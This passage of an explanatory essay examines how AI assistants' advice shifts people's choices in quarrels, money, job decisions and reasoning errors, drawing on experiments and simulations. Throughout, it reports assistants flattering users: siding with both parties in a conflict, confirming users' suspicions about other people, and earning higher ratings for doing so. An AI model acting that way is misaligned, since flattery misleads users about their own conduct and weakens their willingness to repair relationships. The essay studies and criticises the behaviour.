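| Assistant that only agrees | 60% | 60% | 20 points |
| Mutual friend who blames them equally | 50% | 57% | 14 points |

An assistant that only agrees leaves the couple where they were. But if they would otherwise have talked to the mutual friend, they end up 6 points further apart than that conversation would have left them. Neither partner can detect the problem from their own chat, because each reply is reasonable given what that partner told the assistant.

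Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested nearly this. They took 1,000 conflicts from the same Reddit forum, each told once by the person whom readers had cleared and once from the side of the person at fault. In one version of a conflict, a 15-year-old is angry with their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner first. In the other, the mother asks whether she was wrong to take a much-needed night out with her coworkers. The researchers asked four assistants for a one-word verdict on each version, through both consumer apps and developer interfaces.

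| Assistant | Cleared both sides, consumer app | Cleared both sides, developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |

Clearing both sides may sometimes be a fair response to two slanted accounts. But ChatGPT, given the same accounts, cleared both sides more than twice as often in its app as through the developer interface, so something about the product itself must also matter. Klem and Peters suggest that companies' instructions to be warm and supportive could be responsible, but their study can't confirm this, and DeepSeek's app cleared both sides less often than its developer interface did.

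An assistant that is lenient with everyone, whoever is asking, would also clear both sides often. One that acquitted two people in three at random would clear both parties in about 45% of quarrels. The apps gave the same result on all three attempts for 91% of the pairs, so chance doesn't explain their verdicts, but a consistent tendency to avoid blaming anybody might. Even then, Maya and Tom would both come away believing that they had nothing to apologise for.

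### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then measured how such replies affect people, in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, 804 and 801 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum where readers had blamed the poster but OpenAI's GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. Afterwards, everyone rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, make things better or change their own behaviour.

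| | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, first experiment | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, second experiment | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Each number is the difference between people who got the flattering reply and people who got the critical one. The differences were smallest when people discussed their own lives, which is closest to real use. Even then, flattery raised people's belief that they were right by about 25% and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by about 10%.

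These effects were the same whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and whether or not people were told that a human had written it, although they trusted the supposed human more. A flattering friend would therefore probably do the same harm as a flattering assistant, and the assistant is worse only if it flatters more often or is easier to reach.

In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. This difference can compound in a couple. If a quarrel ends as soon as either partner apologises, and the two decide independently, the chance that neither apologises rises from 6% (25% of 25%) with criticism to 25% (50% of 50%) with flattery, so about four times as many quarrels go unresolved. These percentages are only an illustration,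 because real partners respond to each other and the participants who imagined a dispute were all playing the person at fault.

An important weakness of the experiments is that they compared flattery with criticism and had no neutral reply. According to the preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title, one chatbot in the live chats was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was told to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. The difference of 1.03 therefore combines the effect of flattery with the opposite effect of criticism. If the two effects were equally strong, flattery alone raised people's sense of being right by only about half a point. The researchers acknowledge the missing baseline and explain that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval.

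### Do people want to be flattered?

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' live chats rated the flattering chatbot's replies about 9% higher in quality than the critical one's. They also trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. The researchers conclude that companies have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, since it keeps people coming back. By this argument, sycophancy would go from a flaw in some replies to a lasting feature of every major assistant.

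The missing baseline matters here too, because people may prefer an assistant that approves of them to one that condemns them without wanting more flattery than they already get. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this by comparing an ordinary chatbot with a version they had instructed to be more sycophantic. People found the sycophantic version less useful and enjoyed it less, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. The researchers also sent standard opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. Together, the two studies suggest that people like a certain amount of agreement and that assistants may already provide about that much.

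Sharma and colleagues, two of whom were at Anthropic, used automatic classifiers to search 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for exchanges with the potential to give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with the assistant's or take over decisions that should reflect their own values. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Users who rate conversations are probably not typical, but an assistant trained on such ratings would learn to do more of what worried the researchers.

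Severe cases were rare. The most common severe type, a potential to distort the user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe cases of any type made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health, and under 1% of those on software development.

Flattery was the main way these conversations threatened to distort beliefs, well ahead of invented facts, and the most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. These conversations also tended to escalate. The user voiced a suspicion, Claude confirmed it, and the user built a larger claim on the confirmation. When users asked for moral verdicts or decisions, the conversations mostly stayed at the same level. In the model, an assistant that exaggerates by half (k = 0.5), with a weight of 0.3,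 moves a person 15% further from the average each time, which doubles the distance after five rounds.

The researchers could usually see only that a conversation might do harm. They found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some people sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because someone who regrets a break-up months later has no reason to return to the chat and mention it.

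### Does agreement change the decision?

The strongest evidence against this view is that Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot flattered people and still brought their choices closer together. It gave 63% more arguments for the side a participant already favoured than against it, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. Even so, about 38% of its arguments went against the participant's side. Choices converged more when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments and stated more facts. In terms of the model, its tone was agreeable, but the content of its advice pulled people towards the middle.

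The more sycophantic version weakened this pull, so flattery does affect people. But even that version did not drive them significantly further apart than people who had no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann propose that users expect some flattery and discount it, and are misled only when they get more than they are used to or don't know to expect it. This fits their finding that choices converged more among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less.

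The experiment's economic tasks didn't involve judging anyone's character. Quarrels may be different, because the assistant knows about them only through the person asking. Someone asking about a partner can leave out the facts a counterargument would need.

Agreement could also affect decisions by raising people's confidence, without moving their opinion. Suppose Maya thinks there is a 50% chance that she is in the right, and the assistant then clears her. How much more confident she should be depends on how often it clears people who are in the wrong:

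odds after = odds before × P(cleared if in the right) / P(cleared if in the wrong)

In Klem and Peters' data, ChatGPT's app cleared both sides in 45% of conflicts, so it must have cleared the side at fault at least that often. It is therefore at most 1/0.45, or about 2.2, times as likely to clear Maya if she is in the right as if she is at fault, and her confidence that she is in the right should rise from 50% to at most 69%. If she believes the assistant is an impartial judge that is right nine times out of ten, her confidence will rise to 90%, at least 21 points more than the reply justifies.

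People do seem to make this mistake. In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, flattery had a larger effect on people who thought its source was objective, and participants often described flattering chatbots as "fair" or "honest". *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) examined the same problem outside personal quarrels, asking 557 people to discover a hidden rule and comparing feedback that confirmed their guesses with feedback that could prove them wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann cite this work as evidence that AI may strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for existing beliefs.

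Greater confidence is not always a bad sign. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment also became more confident in their choices after using the chatbot, and they became more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Confidence does harm when it stops someone from checking further, or when it leads someone who was already leaning towards leaving a partner to leave.

Sycophancy's effect on a whole population's decisions also depends on how common it is. The first worked example assumed that the assistant exaggerated everyone's lean, which added about 18,000 resignations per million people. If it does so in only 9% of conversations, as Anthropic's figure suggests, and has no effect in the rest, the increase is about 1,600. At the 25% rate for relationships, it would be about 4,600 per million for a similarly rare decision, such as moving out. The group most determined to stay would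 grow by the same number.

These figures don't account for the loss of a friend who would have disagreed. If the assistant replaces that friend, even a reply that only agrees has an effect, and it won't appear in any count of sycophantic conversations. It is still unclear whether assistants do replace friends. In Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), *Tailored to you*, 992 people discussed relationships with a Google DeepMind chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers found that seeking advice from AI can affect how willing people say they are to seek it from other people. But every group in the study used a chatbot, so part of any change could have come from spending five days thinking about relationships.

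## The case that a good shared adviser corrects mistakes people have in common

A friend who would have given different advice may also be wrong. Someone who saves too little probably has friends who save too little, and asking ten of them won't reveal the problem. An assistant that leans towards saving might reveal it, and could correct the mistake across a whole population because it gives everyone who asks the same push. On this view, that shared push helps wherever most people err in the same direction, and people lose nothing by becoming more alike if they converge on a better choice.

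### When a shared tilt helps

Suppose each person has a best choice, t, on the same scale as their leaning, x. A shared error, d, puts everyone too low by the same amount. Each person also has a private error, e, which averages zero across people and has a standard deviation of σ:

x = t − d + e

The average squared error is d² + σ². A friend's advice can reduce only σ², the private part, because if the friend is also too low by d, any blend of their views will be too low by d. Spiro cites a correlation between human forecasters' errors, which suggests that people do share such errors.

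An assistant with an upward tilt moves everyone by wb, the weight on its advice times the tilt. The average squared error becomes

(wb − d)² + σ²

which is lower than before for any shift between 0 and 2d. The tilt therefore doesn't have to be exactly right. If the shared error is as large as the typical private one, a shift of exactly d halves the average squared error, and a shift half or one and a half times that size still cuts it by three-eighths.

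Giving everyone the same answer can also help. If one choice is best for everybody and the assistant recommends it, giving its advice a weight of 0.3 reduces each person's error by 30% and the average squared error by 51%. People's choices become more alike only because their mistakes shrink. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot made people's choices both more alike and more accurate.

If people's best choices differ, a common answer also pulls them away from what suits them. Write τ for the standard deviation of their best choices, and suppose the answer is right for the average person. The average squared error is then

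w²τ² + (1 − w)²(d² + σ²)

If people give the shared advice a weight of 0.3, it improves their decisions on average unless τ, the spread in what is best for different people, is more than about 2.4 times the typical size of their mistakes. The case for a shared adviser is strongest where people make large mistakes and need similar things, as they may with retirement saving. It is weaker for a decision like whether to have a child.

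### A lifetime of following financial advice

In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues estimated what would happen if people followed an assistant's advice on money throughout their lives. They first asked 1,000 American adults on the survey platform Prolific to write three messages to an AI adviser: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year and one asking how to invest. The first message averaged 43 words and the other two averaged 27 each. The researchers removed answers that were too vague or looked machine-written, which left 952 sets of messages.

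They then simulated 1,000 lives from age 22 to 89. For each year, the program picked messages written by a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced the respondent's figures with the simulated person's. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered in 200 words or fewer, and a smaller model turned the answer into dollar amounts for spending, saving and four types of investment. The program then randomly drew the next year's pay, any job loss and investment returns, in line with historical US data.

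In one example, a 22-year-old who earns $29,480 and has no savings wants a fairly safe way to start investing. GPT-5.2 suggests building an emergency fund, saving 15% to 30% of income and buying a fund that tracks the whole stock market. The smaller model converts this advice into $22,847 of spending, $1,000 in safe assets and $5,633 in shares.

Most people would do better with this advice than they do now, judged by life-cycle theory, economists' usual account of how to spread spending and risk over a lifetime. In the March 2026 version of *AI Financial Advice*, over 99% of the simulated people came to own shares, while a third of the survey's respondents owned none. Almost all the simulated people had more than $10,000 by age 30, while over 20% of respondents in every age group had less. The recommended proportion of savings in shares fell after age 45, as the theory advises, but the proportion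 respondents actually held did not.

Much of this comes from advice the assistant gives consistently. Only 6% of respondents mentioned emergency savings or ready cash, but 83% of GPT-5.2's replies did. An assistant that only echoed its users would have left the subject out. Choukhmane and colleagues got similar results from Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, so people who switched assistants would probably get similar advice.

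The advice also had flaws, and everyone who followed it would share them. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and GPT-5.2's advice led them to cut spending by about half too, even when they had plenty of savings. In the researchers' life-cycle model, people draw on those savings and their spending barely falls.

GPT-5.2 also let portfolios drift. If share prices rise, someone who wanted 60% of their money in shares may end up with 64%, and has to sell some to get back to 60%. The simulated people left essentially all of this drift in place, whereas an earlier study cited in the paper found that real investors leave only about half of it. The assistant would therefore make a common human mistake worse, possibly because it mostly advised people on where to put new savings, and much less on what to do with existing ones.

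A third oddity is how much saving the assistant recommended. The life-cycle model can explain this advice only if a person values spending next year about 4% more than the same spending this year, though people normally prefer to have things sooner. The simulated people reached 65 with over $1 million and then withdrew it very slowly. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the assistant may in effect be paternalistic, recommending extra saving to people who would otherwise save too little.

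Some of these flaws came from the way people asked. When the researchers replaced the respondents' messages with a detailed prompt that described the person's finances and mentioned life-cycle planning, spending fell less after a job loss, and the level of patience implied by the advice became more typical. The portfolios drifted just as much as before. Most users won't write such a prompt, so they would need an assistant that asks for the details.

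### Who gets which advice

The researchers also simulated lives using only one group's messages at a time, with the same luck in pay and investments for every group. Wealth at age 60 differed between groups by about 4% to 6%.

| Whose messages | Difference in wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Low rather than high financial literacy | −4.1% | Less money in shares |
| No previous use of AI for financial advice | −5.7% | Less saving |
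| Women rather than men | −4.1% | Less money in shares |

To find out why men and women got different advice, the researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the messages of the 83% of respondents who hadn't revealed their gender. Messages written by women led to 0.92 percentage points less in shares than messages written by men, regardless of the label. The label "I am a woman" lowered the figure by another 0.54 points, regardless of who wrote the message. About two-thirds of the difference therefore came from what people asked, and one-third from how the model responded to their stated gender. Women were more likely to mention debt, for example, and men to mention shares. In the July version, labels for race made essentially no difference.

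The third that comes from the model isn't necessarily a mistake, since women may on average want to take less risk. But it could also be a stereotype from the training data, and the researchers can't tell which.

These differences are small compared with the advice's overall effect. In the full simulation, women's messages led to about 3.5 percentage points less in shares than men's, while following the advice would raise the typical shareholder's proportion in shares by 20 to 30 points. If the theory is right about what people need, a woman who follows the advice still ends up much better off than she would without it, though she gains less than a man.

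### How much of the advice people follow

The simulation assumes that everyone follows the assistant's advice exactly, every year for life. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, tested something closer to real behaviour. They asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among 11 investments, then showed each person either the riskier or the safer of two AI-generated portfolios and let them revise their choices. A bonus depended on how the investments performed.

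People's final portfolios reflected about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations. Of the participants, 81% changed their portfolios, and nearly all of them moved towards the recommendation, closing about half the gap. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference. If people followed GPT-5.2's advice to the same extent, the typical shareholder's proportion in shares would rise by 7 to 11 percentage points, instead of the 20 to 30 points expected if they followed it fully.

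Partial compliance might make the excessive saving advice less harmful. If people move 37% of the way toward the recommended amount, an assistant that recommends the right amount corrects only 37% of their error. One that recommends too much may get them closer to the right amount, though the few who follow it completely would save too much. People may also ask again, and someone who closed 37% of the remaining gap each year would close 90% of the original gap in five years, though Choi and colleagues tested only one round of advice.

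Their experiment also shows that people can follow advice without benefiting from it. Participants who saw the riskier portfolio took more risk and had higher expected returns, but Choi and colleagues found no detectable difference in expected return relative to risk. An assistant that favored risky investments could push a whole population into riskier pensions without making anyone a better investor.

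Choukhmane and colleagues' simulation also holds the returns on shares fixed, but prices would respond if a third of the population started buying them. Its measure of success is theoretical, since nobody has yet tracked people who took the advice for decades.

### A push towards change

For decisions such as leaving a job, there is no agreed theory of what people should do. In *Heads or Tails* (2020), the economist Steven Levitt got around this by randomly pushing people one way or the other and later asking how happy they were. In 2013 he set up a website where people who couldn't make up their minds could toss a virtual coin to decide. Heads usually meant making a change, and tails meant staying as they were for at least two months.

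Over about a year, people made 22,511 usable coin tosses. The most popular question on the site's list was whether to quit a job (2,186 tosses), followed by whether to break up with a partner (1,686). Levitt surveyed people two and six months later. About 30% had also named a friend or relative, whom he surveyed separately.

People who got heads were 24.9 percentage points more likely than people who got tails to report a change within two months. For decisions that independent raters considered important, such as quitting a job or having a child, the difference was 11.1 points.

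Levitt estimated how a change affected happiness by comparing everyone who got heads with everyone who got tails and attributing the difference to those whose behaviour the coin had altered. People who changed probably differed in other ways from people who stayed, so comparing those two groups directly could have been misleading. The table gives the estimated effects on a ten-point scale.

| | Extra chance of a change at two months | Happiness at two months | Happiness at six months |
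|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 24.9 points | +0.04 | +0.48 |
| Important decisions | 11.1 points | +0.55 | +2.15 |
| Less important decisions | 36.4 points | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Quitting a job | 5.9 points | +0.91 | +5.20 |
| Breaking up | 16.7 points | +0.64 | +2.70 |

None of the happiness results is statistically significant at two months. At six months, all of them are significant except the one for less important decisions. At two months, people whom the coin had prompted to change were also more likely to think they had decided correctly.

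Undecided people who made a change because of a coin toss were happier. If they had been weighing up their options well, they should have done about equally well either way, so the result suggests that undecided people lean too far towards staying put, which economists call status quo bias. In *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), a press release, Levitt recommends that people who can't decide "choose the action that represents a change", which amounts to tilting every undecided person towards change.

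The result is relevant to the extra 6,000 resignations in the first worked example, which came from people who were close to leaving, as many of Levitt's participants were. If such people usually gain from leaving, an encouraging assistant helps them and a cautious one harms them. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) notes that studies disagree on whether today's models favour change, so it is unclear which kind of assistant they resemble.

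The estimate of 2.15 points is much less reliable than it looks. For important decisions, it implies that people who got heads were only about 0.24 points happier at six months than people who got tails. The coin changed the decisions of about 11% of them, so the estimate is 0.24 divided by 0.112. That division also multiplies any error in the 0.24 by about nine. The 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 3.4. The estimate for quitting a job, 5.2 points, is hard to believe because it would take someone from miserable to delighted.

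The 0.24 figure is more useful for judging a shared adviser because it estimates the average gain from telling everyone in this group to change rather than stay, including people who ignore the advice.

The participants were also unusual. Many were fans of *Freakonomics*, most tended to be young, male and highly educated, and all were willing to consider letting a coin decide. Levitt accepts that such people probably followed the coin more often than others would. They might also be unusually slow to make changes, and so benefit more from being prompted, but Levitt argues that in that case the benefit should also have appeared at two months.

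Many people dropped out. Levitt received 13,935 surveys at two months and 8,159 at six, partly because the experiment ended before some were due. In the working-paper version of *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2016) used the friends' reports to check for bias. People who had followed the coin were more likely to answer the survey, which may account for about a fifth of the coin's apparent effect on behaviour. He found no sign that happy people who got heads were especially likely to answer, which would have been a more serious problem. But the friends' reports were too few to confirm the effect on happiness, and Levitt called the results "merely suggestive".

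Unlike a coin, an assistant can give reasons and take someone's savings into account, which could make its influence better. But its influence could also be worse, because it can persuade people who were never close to undecided.

### Help with faulty reasoning

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research company that began as a government unit, tested whether AI could correct well-known errors of reasoning. In BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States answered questions in one of four groups. The first had no AI. The second could choose to consult a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the third had to send it at least one message before answering. The fourth also had to consult the chatbot, but BIT had instructed that version to ask questions that encourage reflection instead of giving answers.

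Each scenario came in two versions that differed in a detail meant to mislead people:

- **Sunk cost:** a club has booked a hotel room for a meeting when a better room becomes available free. It has already paid either $300 or $30, neither of which it can get back.
- **Outcome bias:** a taxi driver takes the route that is late 11% of the time instead of the one that is late 15% of the time. The passenger either catches or misses the flight, and the driver must choose a route for next time.
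- **Anchoring:** people see a random number, either 100 or 50,000, before estimating how many babies are born in the United States each day. The answer is about 9,900.
- **Decoy:** a magazine offers a cheap online subscription and an expensive one that includes print. Half the participants also see a print-only subscription at the same price as the expensive one.

The table shows how much the misleading detail changed people's answers, so a smaller number means less bias.

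| | No AI | Had to consult the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost: share keeping the hotel | 29 points | 16 points |
| Outcome bias: share switching to the worse route | 32 points | 10 points |
| Anchoring: median estimate of births | 24,000 | 2,000 |
| Decoy: share choosing the cheap subscription | 10 points | 30 points |

The chatbot greatly reduced three of the errors but tripled the fourth, the decoy effect. When the print-only decoy was present, the chatbot could correctly explain that the offer was there to make the expensive subscription look good, and still recommend that subscription. Without the decoy, it sometimes misapplied the idea of anchoring and steered people to the cheap subscription. Someone who read only the explanation might well have trusted the recommendation.

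The version that encouraged reflection didn't significantly reduce any of the four biases, although it made people's answers to a pair of moral dilemmas more consistent. The improvements came mostly from an assistant that gave an answer. This is a problem for the idea that the safest assistant never takes sides, because an assistant that only helps people think may avoid spreading its own mistakes but fail to correct the ones people already make.

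People didn't seem to learn from the chatbot either. When BIT removed it and gave everyone new problems involving sunk costs and decoys, those who had used it did no better than those who hadn't. Any correction may last only as long as people keep using the chatbot.

The results could be too favourable because people dropped out at different rates. In the group without AI, 94% finished, compared with 70% of those who had to consult the chatbot and 65% of those who got the reflective version. More people probably quit the chatbot groups because waiting for replies was tedious. BIT calculates that, in the worst case, the uneven dropout could greatly weaken or even reverse some of the results. The choices were also hypothetical, and newer models might handle the decoy better.

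An assistant can correct a common human error only if it doesn't make the same error, and a model trained on human writing may well make it too. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) tested language models on classic questions about risk. Telling them to act as rational investors made their answers slightly more rational. Giving them the main findings of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on human errors instead cut rational answers by about 29% and increased humanlike ones by about 20%.

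### The people a good tilt harms

Even a tilt that exactly cancels the shared error will be wrong for some people. If people tend to save too little and the assistant tells everyone to save more, someone who already saves enough will save too much. In the model, a shift of d moves a person further from their best choice whenever their private error, e, is more than d/2. If private errors follow a normal distribution, the share of people harmed depends on how large the shared error is compared with the typical private one.

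| Shared error compared with private errors | Fall in average squared error | People pushed further from their best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 20% | 40% |
| Equally large | 50% | 31% |
| Twice as large | 80% | 16% |

The average result can therefore look excellent while nearly a third of people are worse off. In a possible example from Levitt's data, the estimated gain at six months for important decisions was 3.1 points for people with incomes above $50,000 and 0.6 points for those below. The difference isn't quite statistically significant, but it makes sense that leaving a job would be riskier for someone with little money to fall back on.

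An assistant can reduce this harm by tailoring its advice. For instance, GPT-5.2 advised people who mentioned an uncertain economy to save more and hold fewer shares. But only about a third of Choukhmane and colleagues' respondents gave a dollar amount when they described their finances, so the assistant often had little information to work with. It also changed its advice in response to a single sentence about gender, which may have been a poor guide to what that person needed.

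The harm from a wrong push also depends on whether the person can reverse the decision. Someone who saves too much this year can spend more next year, but a worker who resigns may not get the job back. Wrongly pushing 31% of people might therefore be acceptable for advice about saving but not for advice about resigning, even if the average person gained equally from both.

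## The case that people's own judgement keeps the effect small

An assistant's tendency to recommend resigning matters only if people act on it, and people ignore much of the advice they get. Sceptics therefore expect any assistant's habits to have a small effect. They argue that users discount what it tells them, ask other people too, and bring different questions that get different answers. Without the assistant, users would have turned to a parent, a doctor, a bestselling book or a search engine, all of which have biases of their own.

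The last of these points is easy to add to the model. If w and b are the weight and tilt of the assistant's advice, and w′ and b′ are those of the counterfactual adviser, then the assistant moves the average decision by

wb − w′b′

In the first worked example, the assistant moved the average by wb = 0.1 standard deviations, which added about 6,000 resignations per million people. Suppose people's friends also lean towards quitting, with a tilt of 0.2 and the same weight of 0.3. The friends would have moved the average by 0.06 anyway, so replacing them with the assistant adds about 2,500 resignations. If the friends lean towards staying by the same amount, replacing them adds about 9,000. Other advisers make the effect smaller only when they lean the same way as the assistant.

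Differences in what people ask offer less protection. They make the replies vary, as they did when men and women asked for financial advice, but over millions of people that variation averages out, and any overall tilt in the advice remains.

### How far people move towards advice

Psychologists measure w in an experiment called the judge–adviser system. A participant estimates something, such as the distance between two cities, then sees another estimate and may revise their own. The researchers then calculate the weight:

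w = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. If two estimates are equally good and independent, averaging them is usually best, which means giving the advice a weight of 0.5. Participants typically moved less than halfway towards the advice, a habit known as egocentric discounting. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own view but not the adviser's. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* reviews experiments with algorithmic advice, which show similar discounting.

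| Source of the advice | Weight | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser who seems low quality | 0.32 | Bailey and colleagues |
| Adviser with no sign of quality either way | 0.37 | Bailey and colleagues |
| Adviser who seems high quality | 0.48 | Bailey and colleagues |
| Algorithm, perception and forecasting tasks | 0.35–0.45 | *Algorithm-based advice taking* |
| Algorithm, general knowledge | 0.41 | *Algorithm-based advice taking* |
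| Algorithm, business forecasts | 0.28 | *Algorithm-based advice taking* |
| Algorithm advising national security professionals | 0.15–0.30 | *Algorithm-based advice taking* |

The 0.3 in the worked examples is therefore a reasonable guess, and it already includes the discounting that sceptics have in mind. Across the table's range, from 0.15 to 0.48, an encouraging assistant with a tilt of a third of a standard deviation would add between 2,800 and 10,100 resignations per million people.

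The average weight people give to advice can also hide very different reactions. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues sorted more than 100,000 judgements from 49 studies by whether people ignored the advice, adopted it outright or compromised. Compromise was the most common choice overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people ignored the advice more often than they compromised.

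People who ignore the advice preserve the variety of views in a population much better than they protect its average view. In an extreme case, 30% of people adopt the advice completely and 70% ignore it, so the average weight is still 0.3. With a uniform tilt, 3.0% of people then resign, almost the same as the 2.9% who resign when everyone moves a little. With a single common answer at the average view, the share who resign falls from 2.3% to 0.2% if everyone moves 30% of the way, but only to 1.6% if 70% ignore the answer.

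Deciding whether to leave a partner is also very different from estimating distances or coffee sales. Bailey and colleagues found that when nothing indicated the adviser's quality, people gave more weight to advice on subjective or uncertain matters than on questions with a definite answer. Personal decisions are usually subjective and uncertain, so a weight of 0.3 could be too low for them.

### A trial of AI advice in Britain

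The UK AI Security Institute's trial tested whether people act on an assistant's advice in their own lives. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025) recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Participants chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups.

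In eight of the groups, participants discussed their chosen subject. These groups covered every combination of three settings: whether GPT-4o had extra safety instructions, whether it was told to give practical steps, and whether it had the participant's personal details. The ninth group chatted about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants came back and reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

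In the eight advice groups, 75.6% of people said they had followed the advice. Giving the assistant people's personal details raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%, while the other two settings made no reliable difference. Even among people whose problems were rated very severe, 62% reported following the advice, and the rate was also above 60% for advice that automatic graders considered high-stakes.

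These results weaken the sceptical view less than they seem to, because 59.5% of the people who had only talked about hobbies also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. GPT-4o made suggestions in those conversations too. Some participants would presumably have done the suggested thing anyway, and some may have said yes because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it. Both effects also inflate the 75.6% for personal advice. The 16-point gap between the two rates removes at least part of that inflation, so it is a better measure of the influence of personal advice than the 75.6% alone. It is still imperfect, because a suggestion about gardening may be easier or harder to follow than one about a difficult boss.

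Neither number shows what would have happened if the chatbot had advised the opposite. If an assistant told everyone to do what they already planned to do, and three-quarters of them carried out their plans, 75% would truthfully report following its advice even though it had changed nothing.

Levitt's coin tosses show how large the difference can be. When heads and tails are equally common, and heads makes a change more likely by d, the share of people whose behaviour matches the coin is

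(1 + d) / 2

Across all decisions, people were 24.9 percentage points more likely to make a change when the coin told them to than when it told them not to, which means about 62% did what the coin said. For quitting a job, the gap was only 5.9 points, but about 53% still did what the coin said. The coin's result was unrelated to what people wanted, so about half would have matched it by chance. An assistant that picks up on what people already want would see them follow its advice well over half the time, even if the advice had no influence.

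One result from the British trial suggests that the advice did more than repeat what people already planned to do. Participants were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, and surprising advice is less likely to match what someone already intended. This is only a correlation, because Luettgau and colleagues did not vary how surprising the advice was.

The researchers report that most participants brought fairly low-stakes problems, so the trial provides little evidence about decisions like resigning. The share of people who followed the advice also varied by topic, from 73.0% of those who discussed health to 64.8% of those who discussed careers. These figures come from a separate count in which all the rates were lower than the headline figure.

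Following the advice had no lasting benefit over chatting about hobbies. Just after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up two or three weeks later. The advice may have changed little that mattered, or the follow-up may have come too soon to tell, since Levitt found no significant gain in happiness at two months but a large one at six.

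A larger version of the trial appeared in August 2026. According to ぱふぅ家のホームページ's *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), a summary on a Japanese website, it covered 6,474 people and added Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3 Pro. Between 75% and 79% of people in the advice groups reported following the advice, compared with 55.4% in the hobby group, so the gap grew to about 20 points or more. As in the first trial, more than 65% reported following high-stakes advice, and none of the three models produced a lasting gain in well-being. The larger trial makes it unlikely that the first result was specific to GPT-4o, but it used the same comparison group and again relied on self-report.

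### Who would have advised them instead

To compare an assistant with the adviser people would otherwise have had, an experiment needs a group that talks to a person. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), Maier, Wong and colleagues entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided alone. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisers.

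People evidently can think highly of an adviser and still do what they were going to do. Those who talked to the AI gave £25.80 on average, those who talked to a person gave £28.30, and those with no adviser gave £30.40. None of the differences was statistically significant, even though participants had rated the AI about 0.9 standard deviations higher than the human advisers on both trustworthiness and convincingness. The AI also wrote eight times as many words as the humans and affirmed what people were planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the humans.

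The study is too small to rule out a shift that would matter across a population. Donations had a standard deviation of about £24, so the shift of 0.1 standard deviations in the worked example would be about £2.40. The 95% interval for the difference between AI advice and no advice runs from roughly £10 less to £1 more, which includes a decrease of that size.

The AI and human advisers also made similar recommendations, so there was little difference for people to follow. When they suggested an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90. This is surprising, because when Maier and colleagues asked the model the donation question directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it adapted to the person. The result is therefore better evidence that b can shrink during a conversation than that w is small. Testing an assistant's opinions in isolation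 could also greatly overstate the tilt its users experience.

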